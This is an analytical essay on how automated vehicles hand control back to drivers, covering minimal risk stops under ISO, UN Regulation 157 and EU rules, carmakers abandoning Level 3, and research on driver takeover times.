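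Defenders of the automatic backup can reply to this objection that a stop in the middle lane should be compared with what the car would otherwise do. The system stops because it can no longer do its task and nobody has taken over. Without the stop, the car would keep moving with poor information and no driver, which is usually worse. In San Antonio, stopping in the lane before the water would have been far better than what the car did.

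I find this reply convincing as a defence of having some backup, but it doesn't justify a poor one. The difference between a good stop and a poor one can be large.

The international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres (ISO, 2024) applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It covers the manoeuvre from start to finish, but not how the car detects that it needs one. The standard distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. A lane stop can be a straight stop, where the car brakes without following the lane, or an in-lane stop, where it also steers to stay between the markings.

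| Type of stop | What the car must still be able to do | Main danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brake | The car leaves its lane on a bend |
| In-lane stop | Brake and follow the lane | Another vehicle runs into the back of it |
| Shoulder stop | Brake, steer, see behind and find a clear space | A collision while changing lanes |

On a straight road, a car that brakes without steering stops in the same place as one that steers to stay in its lane. On a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that brakes from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² without steering ends up about 13 metres to the side of its lane, which could put it through a barrier. From 60 km/h it drifts only about 0.6 metres. Braking twice as hard from 130 km/h cuts the drift to around 3 metres, but gives the driver behind less time to react. Stopping without steering can therefore be adequate in a traffic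 jam but very dangerous at full speed.

ISO also allows the car to change from one type of stop to another during the manoeuvre. For example, a car heading for the shoulder may have to stop in its lane instead because a broken-down van is in the way.

UN Regulation 157 requires a better backup at higher speeds. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during its minimal risk manoeuvre. The regulation also allows more disturbance to other traffic when a car is trying to get off the road. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3.0 m/s², but during a minimal risk manoeuvre the limit is 3.7 m/s². The gap it leaves to that driver can also shrink from one second to half a second if the car is moving towards a slower lane or the shoulder. These differences give a rough measure of how much extra disturbance regulators will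 accept to avoid a stop in a live lane.

The regulation is less demanding about a car's own shortcomings. It requires the stopping place with the lowest risk achievable under the circumstances, which include system failures. This is closer to the condition a system can attain than to the one it should be expected to attain, in the terms proposed by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. A car that has lost its rear sensors may comply by stopping in its lane, even though a better-equipped car could have reached the shoulder.

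The new reporting rules may not reveal how often this happens either. In April 2026, SAE International noted that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a successful stop in an unsafe location (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The regulation also doesn't define an unsafe location. A fleet could therefore have no failures to report even if its vehicles regularly blocked motorway lanes.

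Industry groups have been working on better descriptions for some time. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) related the right behaviour to the vehicle's surroundings and state, and SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) offers terms for the ways driverless vehicles stop. Shared terms would at least let regulators count bad stops separately.

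The hard cases are places with no acceptable place to stop, such as a long tunnel without a shoulder. If the car needs help halfway through, the only good outcome may be that the driver takes over, which in effect returns the design to the permissive view. Regulation 157's treatment of planned events suggests treating the tunnel entrance as the end of the operating domain. The car would then ask the driver to take over well before the entrance and, if nobody responded, stop while there was still a shoulder.

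## The view that safety should not depend on handover

On the strictest view, an autonomous system must be able to make itself safe wherever its makers let it operate, so that nobody has to act in the seconds before a possible crash. A car that might need its driver to take over halfway through a tunnel should therefore not drive itself through that tunnel.

The first argument for this view is that a system hands over control when it meets something it cannot deal with, so the person tends to take over in worse conditions than a driver usually faces, and after doing something else for a while. Better automation leaves the person less prepared, because it hands over less often and so gives them less practice, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983.

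Supporters of this view can argue that a car that can reach a minimal risk condition by itself doesn't need the driver to be safe, while a car that can't relies on an unprepared person to keep it safe during the failures that the automation handles worst.

### Google's test commuters

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, came to this view after trying a design that relied on drivers to take over. In autumn 2012 it lent modified Lexus cars to employees outside the project for their commutes. The volunteers drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew they were on camera.

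According to the project's monthly report for October 2015, the volunteers liked the system and found commuting less tiring, but they did not keep their promise. One of them turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with. At that speed a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that test users had also napped and put on make-up.

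Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that would never need a driver. It thought that making bored people pay attention was probably as hard as making a car drive itself. It also wanted cars that could carry people who cannot drive.

The trial is weaker evidence against Level 3 than it first looks. The report gives anecdotes but no figures for how often people looked away. The volunteers were also supposed to supervise constantly, as in a Level 2 car, which a Level 3 user doesn't have to do. A volunteer who napped would have failed as a Level 3 user too, but one who glanced at a phone would not have. The trial doesn't show how many volunteers would have responded to a clear alarm with ten seconds' warning.

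It does show how quickly people come to trust a machine that usually works. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Good Morning America that people are "wired to trust" technology, when Mercedes-Benz was bringing Level 3 to the United States. Krafcik worried that people who had stopped watching would not know what was happening around the car. That applies to Level 3 as well, because someone woken by an alarm may still not know where the other cars are.

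### Koopman on taking credit for the driver

Koopman's main argument is about how engineers account for the driver when they assess a car's faults. Under ISO 26262, the usual standard for faults in car electronics, engineers grade a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could control it. If cruise control cuts out, for example, almost any driver can press the accelerator, so engineers don't have to develop that function as rigorously as the brakes.

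In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Koopman and Michael Wagner argued that a fully automated car cannot take credit for a driver in this way. Its computer has to handle faults and unexpected conditions itself, which makes it much more complicated than a driver-assistance system. The same reasoning is a problem for Level 3 designers, who may still want credit for the person in the seat. Someone who has been watching a film is much less able to catch a fault than the attentive driver normally assumed in the grading.

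An obvious objection to this view is cost, since a car that cannot rely on a person may need two of every component. Koopman and Wagner suggested that the backup could be simpler than the main system, because it only has to bring the car to a safe stop.

Some rough arithmetic shows why this helps. If a backup computer develops a fault on average once in 10,000 hours of running, the chance that it fails is about one in 10,000 during an hour's journey, but about one in 1.8 million during a 20-second stop. The second figure holds only if the backup was working when the stop began, so the car has to check it regularly. It also assumes that whatever disabled the main system has not affected the backup.

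A simple backup may also stop the vehicle in a poor location, and enabling it to reach the shoulder adds back much of the expense.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

Koopman has also used the term "moral crumple zone" to criticise designs that leave drivers to take the blame for a computer's mistakes. The term comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person working with a complex automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the person's expense.

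One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to shut it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and they received much of the early blame.

Another example is the crash of Air France 447, which began when ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The pilots made serious errors, and press coverage focused on them. Elish gave more weight to the automation, which had left the crew with little practice at flying by hand and then suddenly returned control to them. The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona fits the same pattern, since prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

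Elish's argument is about who takes the blame, so it does not by itself show that handover causes more accidents. A design could save lives overall and still treat its fallback users unfairly. But blame also affects safety, because a manufacturer that can attribute a crash to a driver who responded badly has less reason to pay for a better automatic stop.

Level 3 is supposed to prevent this by making the manufacturer liable while the system is driving. That protects a user who is watching a film when the car hits something, but gives less protection to one who grabs the wheel two seconds before the collision, because that user may then count as the driver.

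### Stopping first or asking first

A car that can stop safely may still gain by asking the driver for help first, depending on how good the stop is. The supporters' dilemma assumes it gains nothing, but a driver who takes over successfully can avoid a dangerous stop in a live lane. This benefit has to be weighed against the harm done by drivers who take over badly.

Let *p* be the chance that the driver takes over well and *q* the chance that the driver takes over badly, for example by swerving. In the remaining cases nobody responds and the car stops by itself. If the three outcomes carry risks *h*, *b* and *s* respectively, asking first is safer than stopping straight away when:

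*p* (*s* − *h*) > *q* (*b* − *s*)

The left side is the risk that good takeovers remove, and the right side is the risk that bad ones add. The table uses invented risk values of 0.2 for a good takeover and 10 for a bad one, and assumes that 85% of drivers take over well.

| Where the car stops | Risk of the stop | Asking first is safer if bad takeovers are below |
|---|---|---|
| In a live lane | 1 | 7.6% |
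| On the shoulder | 0.3 | 0.9% |

The real values are uncertain and will differ from road to road. The calculation also leaves out the risk of driving on with a fault while waiting for the driver to respond, which favours stopping at once. Still, as automatic stops improve, asking the driver first should generally bring less benefit, until even a small share of bad takeovers makes it the worse choice. The strict view is therefore strongest for cars that can reliably get off the road. For a car that can only brake in its lane on a motorway, asking first may well be safer if there is time.

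### How the EU approves vehicles without a fallback driver

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) comes close to putting the strict view into law. It sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, including shuttles and taxis within a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. Cars with automated lane keeping remain under UN Regulation 157, so EU law's position on handover depends on the type of vehicle.

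| | UN Regulation 157 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|
| At the edge of the operating domain | The car asks the driver to take over, and stops if nobody does | The vehicle stops, and warns its operator if it has one |
| Monitoring of the driver | The car checks that the driver is available | Does not apply |
| Switching to manual driving | Possible while the car is moving | Possible only at a standstill |
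| After an automatic stop | The car needs manual input to move | The vehicle may continue once its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone |

The standstill rule matters most for what the regulation calls dual mode vehicles, which have a driver's seat and can also drive themselves. Even a qualified, alert person at the wheel cannot take over until the vehicle has stopped. The rule therefore prevents both the bad takeovers in the calculation above and the good ones.

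A vehicle may have an operator, on board or remote, who may not drive it in that role. The operator can request a stop, change the route, or confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary. After an automatic stop, the operator can also ask the vehicle to move itself to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed it covers 100 metres in a minute, which is enough to clear a junction, but it would take ten minutes to leave a tunnel from a kilometre inside.

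The regulation separately allows manual driving at up to 6 km/h for maintenance or after an automatic stop. The person driving may walk alongside with a remote control, within ten metres and in direct sight of the vehicle.

Passengers must have a way to request an automatic stop. If a car drove towards floodwater, as the Waymo did in San Antonio, a passenger could stop it without having to steer. Requesting a stop is a sensible use of human judgement because it is as simple as the action that British nuclear inspectors are willing to accept a crane driver can take quickly.

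The rules still depend on the vehicle detecting when it should stop. The European Commission requires it to recognise the limits of its domain, including rain, fog and poor light, and to anticipate when it will exceed them. A vehicle that misjudges a flood will drive into it, and the standstill rule would prevent an alert person at the wheel from steering away. Under the regulation, losing that chance to intervene is the trade-off for never depending on a handover at speed.

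It is somewhat stricter than Regulation 157 about where the vehicle stops. It calls for the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It does not list the system's own failures among the general excuses, although it allows for damaged brakes or steering. But it defines a minimal risk condition in the usual way, so a stop in a live lane can still qualify.

EU rules have limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes unlimited registrations possible, but only for automated valet parking, and adds technical requirements for that use. It does not change the general rules on stopping.

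The strict view has the fewest drawbacks in parking. The amendment limits these cars to 30 km/h while they park themselves. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 163 metres from 130 km/h. A stopped car that blocks a ramp in a car park is mostly a nuisance. If the car detects that it is damaged or being misused, it must immediately enter a minimal risk condition, after which a driver may switch to manual mode and drive it away.

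### Why carmakers have left Level 3

Carmakers have been abandoning Level 3 as well, but mostly for other reasons. Audi planned to offer a self-driving motorway feature in its A8 in 2017 but gave up in 2020 (Fortune, 2021). Mercedes-Benz got further: it began selling cars with its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022 and later offered it to US customers for $2,500 a year (Fortune, 2024).

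Drive Pilot worked only on congested motorways with detailed map coverage, in fine weather and daylight, at up to 64 km/h, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技. Mercedes later raised the speed limit to 95 km/h in Germany. The permissive view of handover is most convincing in conditions close to these, but the restrictions also left owners with few chances to use the system they had paid for.

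Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in January 2026. According to a news report reposted on Slashdot, the company's reasons were middling demand and high production costs. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the system's value to customers and the difficulty of getting state-by-state approval in the US. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites changes among suppliers.

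At that stage Mercedes still planned a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. By November its chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, was instead describing a plan to improve Level 2 and then go straight to Level 4. 快科技 reported that Burzer expects Level 4 cars to enter production only after 2030, and that he said being first with a technology does not mean it meets customers' needs.

BMW's reasons are similar. Its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series but would return to Level 3 if it found a viable business model. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its own system in 2025 because of cost, limited customer interest and the complexity of validating it.

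These reasons all concern cost, demand or regulation, and none is that drivers failed to take over. That is weak evidence that handover worked well, because a company with Level 3 cars still on the road has little incentive to report handover failures, and slow motorway queues are an easy test of handover. S&P Global concludes that the early systems worked technically but could not pay for themselves.

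When a carmaker calls Level 3 too expensive for what it does, however, part of that expense is the cost of making it safe. WardsAuto reports that moving from Mercedes' new Level 2 system to Level 3 mainly requires fully redundant steering, braking and power. Those parts let a car keep driving after a failure and stop itself if nobody responds. Validation is also expensive, and it too is needed for safety. The narrow limits that made Drive Pilot hard to sell also kept it away from more dangerous situations.

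The replacement for Level 3 should worry supporters of the strict view, because it relies more on the human. Mercedes' new system changes lanes, handles junctions and responds to traffic lights, while the driver keeps watching the road and remains responsible. This resembles the arrangement that Google gave up, though constant driver monitoring, which S&P Global describes as part of the UN rules for such systems, is an improvement on asking people to sign a form. S&P Global expects advanced Level 2 to become the mainstream choice by 2030, with Level 3 a smaller niche.

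### The companies still planning eyes-off driving

General Motors plans to launch a system on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028 that will let drivers take their eyes off the road. Earlier coverage called it Level 3, but in October 2026 Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, rejected that label: "We are not developing L3 autonomy." Anderson sees a gap between systems that need a human ready to take over and systems that don't, and says GM means to skip the first kind, as Walford reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

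GM's stated aim is the closest of these carmakers' to Google's position, but the product is two years away. GM describes a system that can operate safely without continuous supervision, a description that also fits a good Level 3 car. Reports from 2025 described people taking over at motorway exits and in complicated city traffic. It matters more what the Escalade will do if the driver is asleep when it reaches its exit. The test vehicles have redundant steering, braking and power, so GM seems to be building the hardware to handle this safely.

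GM is also studying drivers. *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that hundreds of volunteers have driven in a simulator near Detroit that records their eye movements and signs of stress. An analyst told St. John and Householder that customers will pay more once they can look away from the road, because they get some of their time back.

Other companies are staying with Level 3. Volkswagen plans to put it in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. S&P Global reports that Ford intends to sell it as a paid option. Reuters' *GM, Honda Among Automakers Pushing Toward Level 3 Eyes-Off Driving* (2026) describes companies that think the benefits of eyes-off driving outweigh the added legal liability. These are also commercial judgements, so a successful launch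 would not prove that handover is safe, just as Mercedes' withdrawal does not prove that it is unsafe.

### Moving the human to a remote centre

Critics of the strict view reply that it often relocates the human instead of removing them. A driverless taxi may request help from staff in a remote centre when it encounters a situation it cannot handle. If it needs that help to avoid a crash, it still has a human fallback, who sees the road only through cameras. Elish's concern about blame could also apply to these staff, who may each be watching several vehicles at once.

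I think this reply refutes any claim to have removed people altogether, but the strict view requires only that the vehicle be safe while it waits for them. The EU rules come close to this, since a remote operator cannot drive the vehicle and it must stop at the edge of its domain without requesting human input.

Human error can still cause harm under those rules. An operator who wrongly confirms that a flood has cleared could send a stationary vehicle into the water. But the operator can take a minute to study the pictures or send someone to look, which a driver taking the wheel at 130 km/h cannot do. The operator has this time only while the vehicle is stopped somewhere it can wait safely.

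## Whether the human has enough time

A remote operator looking at a stopped vehicle can take minutes over a decision. A driver who gets a takeover request at motorway speed has seconds, and some simple arithmetic shows whether the handover has any chance of working. It requires that:

*A* > *R* + *W* + *H* + *M*

- *A* is the time available, from when the system crosses the boundary of its operating domain until it would reach the hazard at its present speed.
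- *R* is the delay before the system recognises that it has crossed the boundary.
- *W* is the time the alert takes to reach the person.
- *H* is the time the person then needs to reach stable control.
- *M* is the time that the avoiding manoeuvre uses up, counted back from the hazard.

The time budget runs from the takeover request to the point when harm can no longer be avoided. It equals *A* − *R* − *M* and must cover *W* and *H*. Researchers usually count the budget up to the hazard itself, so their figures are longer by *M*. If a system detects the boundary in advance, it can issue the request before crossing it, which makes *R* negative.

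### A hazard 250 metres ahead

Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, first detects a stationary queue 250 metres ahead and cannot deal with it. At that speed, the car will reach the queue in 6.9 seconds. It needs 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so braking must begin within the first 87 metres, which the car covers in 2.4 seconds. In that time, the car must recognise the problem and alert the driver, and the driver must take control.

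| Speed | Time to reach the queue | Time that braking uses up | Time left for recognition, alert and driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 6.9 s | 4.5 s | 2.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 9.0 s | 3.5 s | 5.5 s |
| 80 km/h | 11.3 s | 2.8 s | 8.5 s |
| 60 km/h | 15.0 s | 2.1 s | 12.9 s |

A slower car gives the driver more time, because it takes longer to reach the queue and needs less road to stop. At 60 km/h the driver has more than five times as long as at 130 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop, would increase the time available at 130 km/h from 2.4 seconds to 4.7, but anyone following would have to brake that hard too.

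A fixed wait does not account for the car's speed. UN Regulation 157 sets a minimum wait of ten seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in that time, so if it did not slow down, it would hit a queue 250 metres ahead after about seven seconds. At 60 km/h, it would travel 167 metres during the wait and still be 83 metres from the queue, and it would need only 35 metres to stop.

The recognition delay leaves the driver less time to take over, and at 130 km/h the car travels 18 metres in each half-second. Hawkins and colleagues recommend working to a smaller domain than the real one, partly because of sensor lag. A reading that hovers around a limit can also make the system flip rapidly between "inside" and "outside", so they suggest biasing the system towards recognising the boundary early. For example, a drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit.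 If the wind rises gradually, the drone will then call for help while it can still fly safely, though some calls will turn out to be unnecessary.

The same inequality gives very different results for slower vehicles. A ship doing 15 knots takes over four minutes to reach a narrow channel two kilometres away. Turning or slowing the ship may use up much of that time, but a mariner already on the bridge should still have enough.

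### First touch and stable control

The human term, *H*, is the hardest to measure, and most experiments measure a shorter interval, takeover time, which ends at the driver's first control action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, gives the usual threshold as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Some experiments accept less. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study from December 2025, drivers had eight seconds to regain control and only had to press a button on the steering wheel, which they could do without having looked in a mirror.

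*Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving* (Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst, 2016) describes an early simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and Hamish Jamson, in which 40 people travelled at 40 mph and had to deal with events such as pedestrians stepping into the road. After an automated stretch, drivers began braking as soon as they heard the alert, but they braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along. Merat and Jamson attributed this to drivers losing awareness of what was happening around the car. Another possible explanation is that drivers expected the automation to handle the events, because it had already handled some by itself.

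Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, later measured how long driving takes to settle after the driver takes back control. Their experiment is probably the source of the York guidance's figure of about 35 seconds. Forty-six experienced drivers completed it in a simulator at the University of Leeds, and the analysis covers 37 of them. They drove at 70 mph along 88 km of three-lane motorway with gentle curves. In one drive, the automation ran for six minutes at a time, then switched off for one minute. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more.

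In both drives, the drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, made exaggerated corrections for another 10 to 15 seconds, and steered steadily after about 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation had switched off because they were looking away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to look back at the road consistently, and their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

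The 40 seconds is the time steering measures took to level off, not a minimum safe time budget. A driver whose steering is still unsettled may well be able to brake. The time was also measured from when the automation switched off, whereas a Level 3 car keeps steering while the driver gets ready. The distinction matters because a car at 70 mph covers 1.25 km in 40 seconds. If every handover needed that long, a Level 3 car could hand over safely only for events it knew about well in advance.

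In other respects the experiment was easy for the drivers. They had all held a licence for more than ten years, had used this simulator and its automation before, and faced no hazard at the handovers in this analysis. Morgan and colleagues describe the less predictable handovers as responses to a critical event, but the driver's own gaze triggered them, so the result is not evidence about emergencies.

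The right value for *H* therefore depends on what the driver has to do next. Braking in a straight line takes little longer than first touching the controls. Moving into a gap in the next lane requires steady steering and a good idea of where the other cars are, so an allowance of tens of seconds seems prudent. A designer who sets *H* to the time for a simple braking response should not count on the driver to steer around the wreckage.

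### When drivers choose their own moment

Most experiments put drivers under time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take without it, for example before a planned motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 drivers used an automated car while either watching the system or reading a newspaper, and took over when prompted. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at 70 mph, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Those who had been reading were slower on average, and their times varied more.

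The 25.7-second figure shows how long a driver may take when nothing seems urgent. The same driver might respond much faster to a shouted warning. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, the researchers warned against using data from emergencies to set the lead time for ordinary handovers. Stanton told the magazine that the challenge for designers was "accommodating the full range of response times" instead of the mean or median.

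### Why the slowest drivers matter most

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It includes 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, which range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and have a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The mean takeover time is a poor basis for a time budget because some drivers respond much more slowly than average, and a crash is most likely in those cases. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. The table gives estimates of how many such drivers would miss various time limits, assuming that their takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed distribution often used for response times.

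| Time allowed for the first touch | Drivers who would miss it |
|---|---|
| 4.3 seconds (the mean) | 42% |
| 7 seconds | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% |
| 14 seconds | 0.1% |

A design that allowed only the average time would fail for two drivers in five. Even after ten seconds, if a fleet made 100,000 handovers a year, the driver would still not have touched the controls in 1,200 of them.

The slowest drivers are probably slower than this curve suggests. Zhang and colleagues note that the published averages left out participants who never reacted. They also found that groups with slower averages varied more, with a correlation of 0.82 between mean and standard deviation, so conditions that slow the typical driver tend to slow the slowest drivers by more. They warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe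 time budget.

Extremely slow responses often have a different cause from ordinary slowness, so a designer cannot predict them by extrapolating from the response times of alert volunteers. They are a strong argument for an automatic backup even if the average driver responds very quickly, because, unlike a nuclear plant, a car approaching a hazard cannot wait half an hour for a person to act.

### What lengthens takeover time

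Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing separate experiments.

| Condition | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Request by sight only, compared with one that includes sound | +1.41 s |
| Large time budget, compared with a small one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
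| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Traffic around the car | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

The results for sight-only requests, closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is better established and suggests that much of the delay is physical, since someone holding a phone has to put it down before they can steer. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks where urgent takeovers are possible, and suggest mounting the screen in the car instead.

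Drivers take longer to take over in heavy traffic because they have more to check. In an experiment by Moritz Körber and others, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation made much less difference. Traffic also limits what the driver can do after taking over, so the manoeuvre itself takes longer.

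Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, partly because they use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, which makes the slower takeovers less worrying. The slowest average in the meta-analysis, 19.79 seconds, comes from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average takeover time should not necessarily be a design target, since a fast response may only mean that the situation was dangerous.

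A sleeping driver needs much more time to take over than a driver doing any of these tasks. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study from June 2025, the driver's seat reclined to 45 degrees when the automation started, and the car indicated whether drivers could sleep. To wake them, the car raised the seat, displayed a red steering wheel and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five. If the driver didn't take over within the 30 seconds, the car came to a standstill.

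At 130 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in those 30 seconds. A car that let its driver sleep at that speed would therefore need more than a kilometre's warning of anything it could not handle, and it would have to deal with any situation that arose without that much warning itself.

### What happens on real roads

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage dangerous events, but people in them may respond slowly because they know they cannot get hurt.

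*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) tested this by comparing 26 people in a simulator with 12 people in a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. In both settings, drivers received an on-screen message and a recorded voice prompt to resume control, and did so when it felt safe.

| Time to resume control | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
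| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The Tesla drivers on the motorway were about a second and a half faster at the median than the simulator drivers, but the comparison favoured them. They could take over by braking, steering or pushing a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a central display. They had also taken extra training for insurance purposes and had used driver assistance before. They were responsible for supervising the car throughout, and a safety driver sat beside them. A Level 3 user watching a film has none of these advantages. Even with them, the slowest Tesla driver took 15.41 seconds to respond, during which a car at 70 mph covers about 480 metres.

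Eriksson and colleagues also report strong correlations between the simulator and road times, and conclude that simulators are a good guide to relative differences on the road. The correlations only weakly support this, because the researchers sorted each set from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and any two lists in ascending order will correlate positively. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but not that something that slows drivers in a simulator will slow them by as much on a motorway.

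Carmakers report even shorter takeover times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But at least some of these drivers were professionals. Google reported an average of 0.84 seconds for its test drivers, whose job was to watch for failures. These figures are a reasonable guide to how quickly an alert expert can react, but a poor one to how quickly customers will.

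Simulator experiments can also underestimate how long people take to respond. In 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, the same participants experienced more than one condition, and people respond about a second faster the second time. *Transition to Manual* had drivers hand over or resume control every 30 to 45 seconds. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request came within a minute of the automation starting. A customer may go weeks between requests. It is unclear whether these effects outweigh the lack of real danger, which slows responses, but for the slowest drivers they probably do.

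Tests of real cars show that the system can also request a takeover too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, published in September 2025, describes two cars that drifted out of their lane at the limits of their automation. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both figures are shorter than the fastest average takeover time in the meta-analysis, so even a trained driver would have had to notice the drift before the request to keep the car in its lane.

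### How long a time budget researchers recommend

Experimenters have most often given drivers seven seconds to take over before the car reaches the hazard. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* uses the same time budget for a simulated crash ahead on a Dutch motorway at 100 km/h. At that speed, the car travels 194 metres in seven seconds, and braking to a stop at 4 m/s² would take half that distance.

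Seven seconds is probably too short for many drivers. Liang and colleagues' review cites an influential 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and others, in which drivers given seven seconds' warning still had little awareness of the situation. Drivers given five seconds reacted faster but drove worse. Across the eleven experiments tabulated in the review, the recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds.

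Liang and colleagues propose calculating the time budget as the predicted takeover time, which ends when the driver first touches the controls, plus a buffer for the time the driver needs after that. From ten experiments, they calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds.

The review does not discuss the fact that in eight of the eleven experiments, researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest one they had tested. If they tested four and seven seconds and found seven better, they recommended seven, although ten might have been better still. The true requirement could therefore be well above the estimate of 8.65 seconds.

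Few experiments have tested much longer budgets. In one that compared budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, 10 seconds was judged acceptable, while in another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. According to the review, results improve as the budget grows beyond the driver's takeover time but get worse again if it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. This is a reason not to demand control too early, but the car can still tell the driver about roadworks two kilometres ahead without yet asking them to steer.

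### Ways to gain time

The most direct way to give the driver more time is to detect the problem sooner. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and cars that can warn one another. If a car ahead reported the stationary queue while the driver was still a kilometre from it, a driver at 130 km/h would have about 23 seconds after allowing for braking, instead of 2.4.

A car can also check in advance whether its planned actions will lead to a situation it cannot reliably handle, such as a difficult construction zone. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch et al., 2020) proposes a planning program that simulates these actions in a simplified model of the road. If the simulation leads to such a situation, the program first looks for another course of action. If it finds none, the car asks the driver to take over well before it gets there.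 This can avoid some handovers altogether, but it depends on the model containing the hazard.

Slowing down helps even when the car has no extra warning. If the car at 130 km/h starts braking gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it sees the queue 250 metres ahead, the time left for recognition, the alert and the driver's response rises from 2.4 to 5.7 seconds. This still assumes that the driver finishes the stop at 4 m/s². If the car braked at 2.7 m/s² from the start, it would stop short of the queue without the driver's help. For an obstacle the car has clearly seen, slowing down to give the driver time is therefore only slightly easier than stopping. Slowing down is more useful when the car is unsure what lies ahead, or when a person could find a way past and avoid a stop.

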